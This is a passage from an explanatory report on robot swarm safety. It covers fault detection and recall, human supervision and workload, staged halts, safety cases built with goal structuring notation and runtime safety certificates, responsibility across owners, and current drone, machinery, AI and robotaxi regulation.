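A second check delays the alarm by a minute, during which a robot moving at 0.25 metres a second can travel 15 metres. Votes from neighbours can arrive sooner, and can catch a fault that one neighbour misses. If each of three neighbours spots a fault 90% of the time, at least two of them will spot it 97% of the time. But voting lowers the detection rate for faults that most observers miss. If each neighbour spots a fault only 40% of the time, at least two will spot it only 35% of the time.

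Requiring several checks or several neighbours to agree does not help much when the errors have a lasting or shared cause. For example, a healthy robot queuing for a charger looks stalled at every check and to every neighbour. Giving the detector the robot's queue status will correct this error.

In preliminary tests by Tarapore and colleagues, detecting a fault took 51 seconds on average when the robots' clocks agreed and 127 seconds when they did not. Either delay is acceptable for arranging a repair but too long for preventing a collision.

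### Acting before the motor fails

After an alarm, a person or the system has to diagnose the cause, because a dirty sensor and a worn motor need different repairs. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) describes a method that diagnoses a new fault by its statistical similarity to faults the swarm has already resolved. The method therefore has little basis for diagnosing a type of fault that the swarm has not seen before. It also relies on robots repairing one another, which O'Keeffe notes today's robots generally cannot do.

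O'Keeffe instead proposes sending a robot back to base while it can still drive. This is predictive maintenance, which means repairing equipment when measurements show that it is wearing out. Many motors fail gradually as dirt builds up, and a clogged motor draws more power to maintain its speed. In O'Keeffe's model, a motor at 80% of perfect condition still reaches 95% of top speed, but its power use has risen from 75% of the maximum to 96%. The fault therefore appears first in the power reading, when a neighbour watching the robot would see almost nothing wrong.

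The detector compares each robot's speed, turning and power use with those of the other robots. In simulation, it typically flagged a worn motor when the motor had fallen to 63% of perfect condition. By O'Keeffe's formula, a robot with both motors in that state can drive at 0.17 metres a second, so it would reach a base 6 metres away in about 36 seconds. If the robot waited until its motors were at 30%, it would set off at less than 0.03 metres a second. If wear then continued at the average simulated rate, the robot would stall after about 3 metres and become an obstacle.

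Sending robots home too early is also a problem, because each trip interrupts their work. Recalling them when a part had fallen to between 60% and 80% of perfect condition gave the best results. The right threshold depends on the distance to the base, since a robot working farther away has to leave sooner.

O'Keeffe compared recalling robots with shutting them down and sending replacements. With ten robots that knew their positions in an open arena, recall collected more than twice as many items. That comparison favours recall, because the detector flagged robots early enough for them to return, which was too early for shutdown to work best. When O'Keeffe gave the shutdown method a perfect detector and its best threshold, recall collected 3% fewer items. Across the other set-ups, recall ranged from 16% worse to 50% better than this ideal version of shutdown.

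The exception was a group of five robots with no positioning system in the open arena, where recall did 78% worse. Five robots were too few to maintain the chain of contacts they needed, and they tended to get stuck. A replacement starting from the base could at least work for a while before it got stuck too.

Recall's clearest advantage is therefore that the operator keeps the robots and can repair them, even when the swarm collects no more items. It cannot help with sudden failures, such as a robot getting caught on an obstacle. It may also miss wear that affects every robot equally. The simulated robots wore out at different rates, but real robots that entered service on the same day might wear out together, so none would stand out. A fixed limit on power use would catch them.

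### How many robots one person can oversee

The largest trials of human supervision took place in OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its field exercises at US Army urban training sites. The final exercise had more than 100 vehicles. According to Oregon State University, a commander selected a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it rather than driving the vehicles. Commanders' estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

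One trained person can therefore direct more than 100 vehicles, but keeping them running takes more people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from OFFSET, lists five roles in the human team: a commander, an operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. If a report says one person supervised a swarm, assessors should also ask who replaced the batteries and recovered broken vehicles.

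Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one person can oversee varies widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. As an invented example, if one person could oversee 5 to 20 robots, a swarm of 1,000 would need 50 to 200 people on duty.

Workload is a better guide to how many operators are needed than the number of robots. If each alarm takes five minutes to handle, the 61 alarms an hour in the earlier example would keep five people fully occupied. Raising an alarm only after two consecutive checks detect a fault would cut this to about five minutes of work an hour, if the checks' errors are independent. But a shared fault that stopped 100 robots at once would create more than eight hours of work. The power cut caused a similar surge for Waymo's remote staff.

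The display affects what an operator can notice. A heat map of robot positions is easier to follow than 1,000 moving dots, but one stalled robot barely changes the map. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

One set of experiments tested how changes in swarm size affect people. In seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one drone vanished and the 34 participants had to name its colour. They were less accurate when a clip had eight more drones than the one before, and more accurate when it had eight fewer. After a drop of only two drones, they tended to report at least as much workload as when the number stayed the same. The effects were modest and the clips were short, so the results are weak evidence about a long shift. They suggest that an operator who takes over a colleague's robots should receive a few at a time.

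### When a command makes things worse

A swarm needs time to settle after each command. Suppose 40 robots are gathering to go through a doorway, and the operator orders them to move when only 30 have arrived. The 30 leave, and the other ten lose radio contact. If the operator had waited another minute, all 40 would have moved. Researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence". In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied it together with communication delays, which are common when the operator is far away.

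Delays can make an operator correct the same error twice. For example, an operator sees that a swarm is 10 metres too far east and tells it to move 10 metres west. The display is 20 seconds out of date and still shows the swarm in the old place, so the operator repeats the command. The swarm ends up 10 metres too far west.

How long to wait depends on how the robots are linked. In the earlier averaging example, four robots in a ring nearly agreed on a speed after five rounds, but four in a line needed 22. A map of the robots' positions may not show the operator which links exist. A display of how much the robots still disagree would be more useful, because it shows whether the group has settled. An emergency stop should never be delayed until the group settles.

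### Ways to intervene

Sending a command to every robot is the fastest option, but a mistake in the command affects every robot that receives it, and robots that have lost contact will miss it. This option suits changes that the whole group needs, but it is excessive for one worn motor because it interrupts 999 healthy robots. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes an interface in which the operator's hand moves a virtual fluid that guides the robots. In principle, this takes the same effort for any number of robots, but the evaluations did not test this because they all used a fixed number, 16 in the technical one.

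Operators can also command a few robots that influence the rest. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered 25 simulated agents towards a pen. They got an average of 20 into the pen with an interface based on shepherding, compared with 10 with teleoperation. Leaving a fifth of the group outside would still be unacceptable if the aim was to clear an exit.

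Influence also spreads slowly. In the earlier line of four robots that averaged their speeds, an end robot that never changed its value took 66 rounds to bring the farthest robot's value close to its own. If an operator stopped one end robot, the others would slow down about as gradually. A swarm that discards extreme values to guard against false reports may never stop, because it can't distinguish a single robot's true report of zero speed from a false one. A stop command therefore has to bypass the averaging rule and carry proof that it came from the operator.

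Isolation suits a fault that affects one robot or one place. The neighbours of the robot with the worn motor can leave it out when they calculate the centre of the group, so that it doesn't hold them back, but still steer round it to avoid a collision. If the cause is a wet floor, the operator can stop more robots from entering that area and let those inside leave.

But isolating an area can cut the swarm in two if the only radio links between the halves pass through it. It can also disable fault detection. Under the voting rule of Tarapore and colleagues, a group of five robots that loses contact with the rest can never reach a verdict, because it cannot produce more than five votes.

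Stopping a swarm in stages is safer than stopping it all at once when stopped robots would create a hazard. Suppose 20 of 1,000 robots are in front of exits when the operator orders a halt. If all 1,000 stop at once, those 20 block the exits. In a staged halt, no more robots may approach the exits, and the 20 have ten seconds to drive clear, enough to travel 2.5 metres at 0.25 metres a second. The other robots stop last so that they do not block the 20.

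A staged halt lets the robots move for ten more seconds, which may be dangerous if they are following a wrong map. The operator should therefore decide in advance which causes call for an immediate halt and which for a staged one, instead of choosing during an emergency as the pilot in Orlando had to. Each robot should also store the whole sequence and time it with its own clock. If each stage needed its own radio command, a robot that lost radio contact after the first would not finish the halt.

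## Building the safety case when no one controls the whole

A speed test or an emergency drill is evidence about one part of a swarm's behaviour. The safety case has to connect many such results to the claim that the swarm is acceptably safe for its stated use. Engineers often draw it in goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram with a different symbol for each part of an argument. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, context sets the conditions under which a claim holds, and a solution is a piece of evidence.

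Each stage of AERoS has an argument pattern, a GSN template that the team completes with its results, as Abeywickrama and colleagues explain.

### A safety case for the cloakroom

The following case is an illustration. It uses the published cloakroom requirements where they fit and invents the rest.

- **Goal 1:** Twenty robots are acceptably safe for storing and returning the coats of 50 guests in one foyer.
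  - **Context:** The floor is dry and smooth, with no step higher than 0.5 centimetres and no more than four robots and boxes per square metre. One trained worker monitors all 20 robots, the most that the published requirements allow.
  - **Strategy:** Argue separately about single robots, robots together and the running of the event. Goal 1 needs all three of the goals below.
- **Goal 2 (devices):** No robot exceeds 0.25 metres a second while guests are in the foyer.
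  - **Solutions:** A speed test of every robot before the doors open, and a test in which engineers inject faults that the speed monitor must catch.
- **Goal 3 (interactions):** The robots never block the fire exit.
  - **Solutions:** A formal model, simulations and laboratory trials of the fire-exit rule.
- **Goal 4 (operation):** Staff can clear the exit within 20 seconds of an alarm, even if the robots' radios have failed.
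  - **Solutions:** Timed drills with the worker who will be on duty, including some with stalled robots that have to be pushed aside.

Goal 2 is stricter than the published speed limit, which applies only within 3 metres of a guest. The stricter version is easier to prove because it does not depend on robots detecting guests. However, robots then take 80 seconds to cross a 20-metre foyer.

Goal 3 is the weakest part of the safety case because the real robots broke the fire-exit rule in the laboratory. The team therefore has to change the design and repeat the trials.

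Trials of the new design need to use all 20 robots. Even 300 trials without a failure would not be enough if they used five robots, as the laboratory trials did. They would put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate per trial for five robots. For 20 robots, the calculation used earlier for larger groups gives a limit of 17% if a blockage takes two robots and 68% if it takes three.

The weakest claim limits confidence in goal 1. In a rough calculation with invented figures, an assessor who is 99% confident in goal 2, 60% in goal 3 and 95% in goal 4 can be at most 60% confident in goal 1, and possibly only 54%. More speed tests would barely change that range.

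### Contracts between components

One company chooses and tests the cloakroom robots, and can switch them off. But when machines from several owners connect during operation, nobody knows the final combination in advance. *ConSerts*, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, argues that this makes it virtually impossible to complete a safety case at design time.

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from farming. A baler, which gathers cut crops into bales, can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. The two may come from different makers, and a scanner from a third may help to steer. If there were, say, ten models of tractor, ten of baler and five of scanner, those 25 products would make 500 combinations to analyse. The products on the market at the time worked only in fixed pairs that their makers had analysed together.

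Assume-and-guarantee contracts reduce this work. A component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. For example, *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* includes a rule that a drone lands when its positioning fails. This rule is a contract that assumes the safety monitor has power and the sensors are active. If the monitor loses power, the guarantee no longer holds, so another part of the design has to cover that case.

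Two contracts fit together if the guarantee of one is at least as strong as the assumption of the other. Suppose a drone's contract guarantees that it will stop in time if position messages are no more than 0.3 seconds old, but its radio's contract only guarantees delivery within 0.5 seconds. The drone could crash even if both components meet their contracts. Engineers can find this mismatch by comparing the contracts before the drone flies.

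Circular contracts are harder to spot. If drone A has to keep its distance only when B does, and B only when A does, both can fly straight at each other without breaking their contracts. At least one contract has to require its drone to keep its distance regardless of what the other does.

### Certificates with conditions that machines check

In 2013, Schneider and Trapp described how machines could evaluate such conditions while running. Their conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, consist of guarantees, demands and runtime evidence. Guarantees are the safety properties a machine can provide, demands are what it needs from other machines, and runtime evidence is what it can check on its own, such as a sensor reading. "And" and "or" rules determine which guarantees currently hold.

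Safety experts or an independent body review the whole argument before issuing the certificate, and the machines only check whether the certificate's conditions hold. Schneider and colleagues apply this approach to the baler, whose certificate has three levels. The highest allows full automation, the next allows it only in certain areas, and the default, which is always available, rules out automated steering and automated starts from a standstill. The required level can depend on the location, because a tractor that starts moving by itself is more dangerous near houses, where more people are likely to be nearby.

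Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes two kinds of check. When machines first connect, software compares their certificates to see whether they could ever work together safely. A monitor on each machine then keeps checking whether the conditions for doing so currently hold. It relies on the majority of recent readings, so one bad reading does not interrupt the work. The software links the certificates in a graph without loops to prevent any guarantee from depending on itself.

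SESAME, an EU-funded research project, applied the method to three search-and-rescue drones. *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes one certificate for each drone and one for the whole mission. Each drone's certificate combines its positioning accuracy with the estimated reliability of its motors, battery and communications to determine whether the drone continues, holds position, returns or makes an emergency landing. The mission certificate then determines whether the other drones need to take over its tasks.

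In one scenario, a drone's battery overheated and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the SESAME system, the drone returned to base at once for a new battery. With it, the drone flew on until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, by which time it had finished the mission. Nikolaou and colleagues report that availability rose from 80% to 91%, which is a gain in work done rather than in safety. A 90% threshold might be tolerable over empty land but would be indefensible over a crowd, so a machine can check a condition perfectly and still be dangerous if people chose the wrong threshold.

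### Two drones that may fly close together

An invented example shows how a certificate can control separation. Two drones from different rescue services normally stay 20 metres apart. To inspect the same building, they may come as close as 5 metres, measured between their reported positions, while flying at no more than 1 metre a second. Drone A's certificate allows this only while all of these conditions hold:

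- A's own position is accurate to within 0.5 metres, the best of the levels in SESAME.
- B guarantees the same accuracy.
- B guarantees to stay at or below 1 metre a second.
- B's latest message is less than 0.5 seconds old.

B has a matching certificate. The 5 metres have to cover everything that could bring the drones closer than their reported positions suggest:

| What the distance has to cover | Metres |
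|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable true gap | 2.0 |
| Position errors of 0.5 m for each drone | 1.0 |
| Approach at 2 m/s for 0.7 s before both drones react | 1.4 |
| Braking by both drones at 2 m/s² | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.9 |

A might rely on B's guarantee for up to 0.7 seconds after it stops being true. B's monitor needs up to 0.2 seconds to confirm that its accuracy has dropped. If B's warning is then lost, A relies on the last good message for another 0.5 seconds, after which it must treat silence as a withdrawal of the guarantee. Otherwise, A would keep relying on the guarantee indefinitely if a radio broke.

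If B's accuracy dropped to 0.75 metres, the total would be 5.15 metres and the drones would have to move further apart. If both drones were accurate only to 1 metre, the total would be 5.9 metres. Cutting the delay from 0.7 to 0.2 seconds would reduce the total by 1 metre, as much as improving both drones' accuracy from 1 metre to 0.5.

The calculation assumes that B's position error stays close to 0.5 metres during the delay. An attacker who sends false positioning signals could make the error grow much faster. In SESAME, a drone's satellite positioning counts as accurate only if a separate security check finds no attack. B could also be Byzantine and falsely confirm that its position is accurate, so A should compare B's reported position with what its own camera shows.

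The certificates cover pairs, so the safety case still needs a claim about the group. A square grid of 100 drones with 5 metres between neighbours is 45 metres wide. If a shared satellite disturbance cancels every permission at once, neighbours need 20 metres between them and the grid grows to 180 metres. The outermost drones could move over spectators even if every drone complied with its certificate.

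### When a member joins, leaves or changes

A new member must pass the compatibility check before it joins, but this check covers only the links between certificates. The safety case may also depend on the size of the group. If a third drone approaches A from the side opposite B, both pairs can satisfy their certificates while A has no room to retreat from either. Similarly, the cloakroom case covers 20 robots, so a twenty-first needs new evidence even if it is identical to the others.

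When a member leaves, the others can no longer rely on its guarantees. SESAME drones can find their position with help from nearby drones when satellite positioning fails. If drone C lands while helping drone A in this way, A may lose its guarantee of accuracy. Drone B would then have to move away from A, even though B may never have exchanged a message with C.

A software update can invalidate a certificate without changing any of its conditions. Two versions may both guarantee accuracy to within 0.5 metres but still behave incompatibly, like the robots described earlier that passed on different sides. Each certificate should name the software version that the experts reviewed, and a drone running another version should fall back to the default distance. In Fraunhofer IESE's software, engineers build the conditions into the monitor during development, so adding a condition also requires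 rebuilding the monitor.

Certificates cannot cover an interaction that nobody has described. The German solar inverters that disconnected at 50.2 Hz had no requirements for one another, so a compatibility check between them would have found nothing wrong. To use certificates on a power grid, someone would first have to set a limit for the whole group of devices and divide it among them.

### Who answers for the whole

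Someone also has to be responsible for each claim in the safety case. One position is that a single operator should answer for the whole system. Schneider and colleagues assume a similar convention in the baler example, where the maker of the baling application is responsible for the whole combination while it runs. The best argument for this position is that one organisation can then see the whole system, stop it and answer to anyone it harms. After the Orlando accident, for example, the drone-show company could add checks that covered the entire show. But 100,000 household heaters have no common operator, and an operator often can't inspect or repair the software it depends on.

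Another position is that each manufacturer should hold the duties. Only the manufacturer can change the design, and one correction can fix every copy. A random delay built into every heater, for example, works even when the owners have no contact with each other. But this approach can miss small contributions that add up to a large one. In the earlier example, a cheap night tariff raised the heaters' demand by 150 megawatts. If 20 manufacturers had equal shares, each could correctly show that its own heaters added only 7.5 megawatts.

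A public body can examine the whole system, across all owners and manufacturers. It can also assign different settings to devices, as Germany did with its inverters. No manufacturer could do that for a competitor's products. But it needs data and legal powers, and it often gets them only after the danger has built up. It is also too slow to intervene in a cascade as fast as the Iberian blackout.

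The positions can be combined. Heater makers could be responsible for the built-in delay, companies that control many heaters could be responsible for the commands they send, and a grid regulator could set the limit on the total. Naming the responsible organisation beside each goal in the safety case would also reveal any goal that has none.

### What the law regulates

Most of the current and planned rules apply to a device or its operator, and few apply to the group.

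| Rule | When it applies | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | The device, or several machines controlled as one |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | The device |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The AI system and the organisation using it |
| US Part 107 drone rules | Now | The operator |
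| US Part 108 drone rules | Final text sent for review in July 2026 | The operator, with some control over groups |
| China's pause on robotaxi permits | From April 2026, easing by July | The group |
| China's standard GB 44721-2026 | From 1 July 2027 | The device and its manufacturer |

The Machinery Regulation treats several machines as one product if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole. A warehouse fleet from one supplier could plausibly qualify, but separately owned heaters would not. It is less clear whether a self-organising swarm qualifies, because its members work as a whole without central control. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design connected products securely and handle their vulnerabilities. This would help limit the spread of infection between robots, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test what many secure products do together.

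The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German occupational safety commission, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. The rules for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028.

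The AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, according to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. The European Commission will instead add requirements to the machinery rules, so in principle a robot manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation rules allows a pilot to fly only one drone at a time without a waiver, so drone shows need a waiver. Most commercial drones also need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Part 108 is meant to make such flights routine. The FAA, the aviation regulator, sent the final text for White House review on 10 July 2026, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026).

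According to AirData, a drone software company, the proposed version of Part 108 would make the operating organisation responsible instead of the individual pilot and would let one flight coordinator oversee several drones. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that larger fleets could need a stricter certificate and that the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. But a certificate for the operator is not evidence that the drones are safe together. The final text may differ from the proposal.

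After the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, China reportedly used the most direct control over a group, which is to limit its size. Two weeks after the stoppage, three ministries called for "regulated and orderly" road testing, CGTN (2026) reported. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says authorities then suspended new permits, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to existing fleets, starting new pilot projects or expanding to more cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the Bloomberg report.

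The pause limited how many cars a shared fault could affect, but it did not make existing fleets safer. An industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. One of the first new permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Ifeng (2026) reported that Baidu's service was operating again in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August.

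On 30 July, China also approved a mandatory national standard for cars that can drive themselves, in at least some conditions, without constant human supervision. Xinhua (2026) reports that it covers Level 3 and 4 automation, including robotaxis. Manufacturers must manage safety from design to operation and prepare a safety dossier for inspection. Independent laboratories will then test the cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to CCTV News (2026).

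The standard requires each system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. That is a sensible test for one car, but it does not address many cars stopping at once, as happened in Wuhan. A hundred attentive human drivers would not all stop in traffic because a shared service had failed.

Ifeng attributed the stoppage to a fault in a cloud system, but The Star reported in late July that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause. Other robotaxi companies therefore could not check whether their own fleets had the same weakness, or add it to their safety cases.
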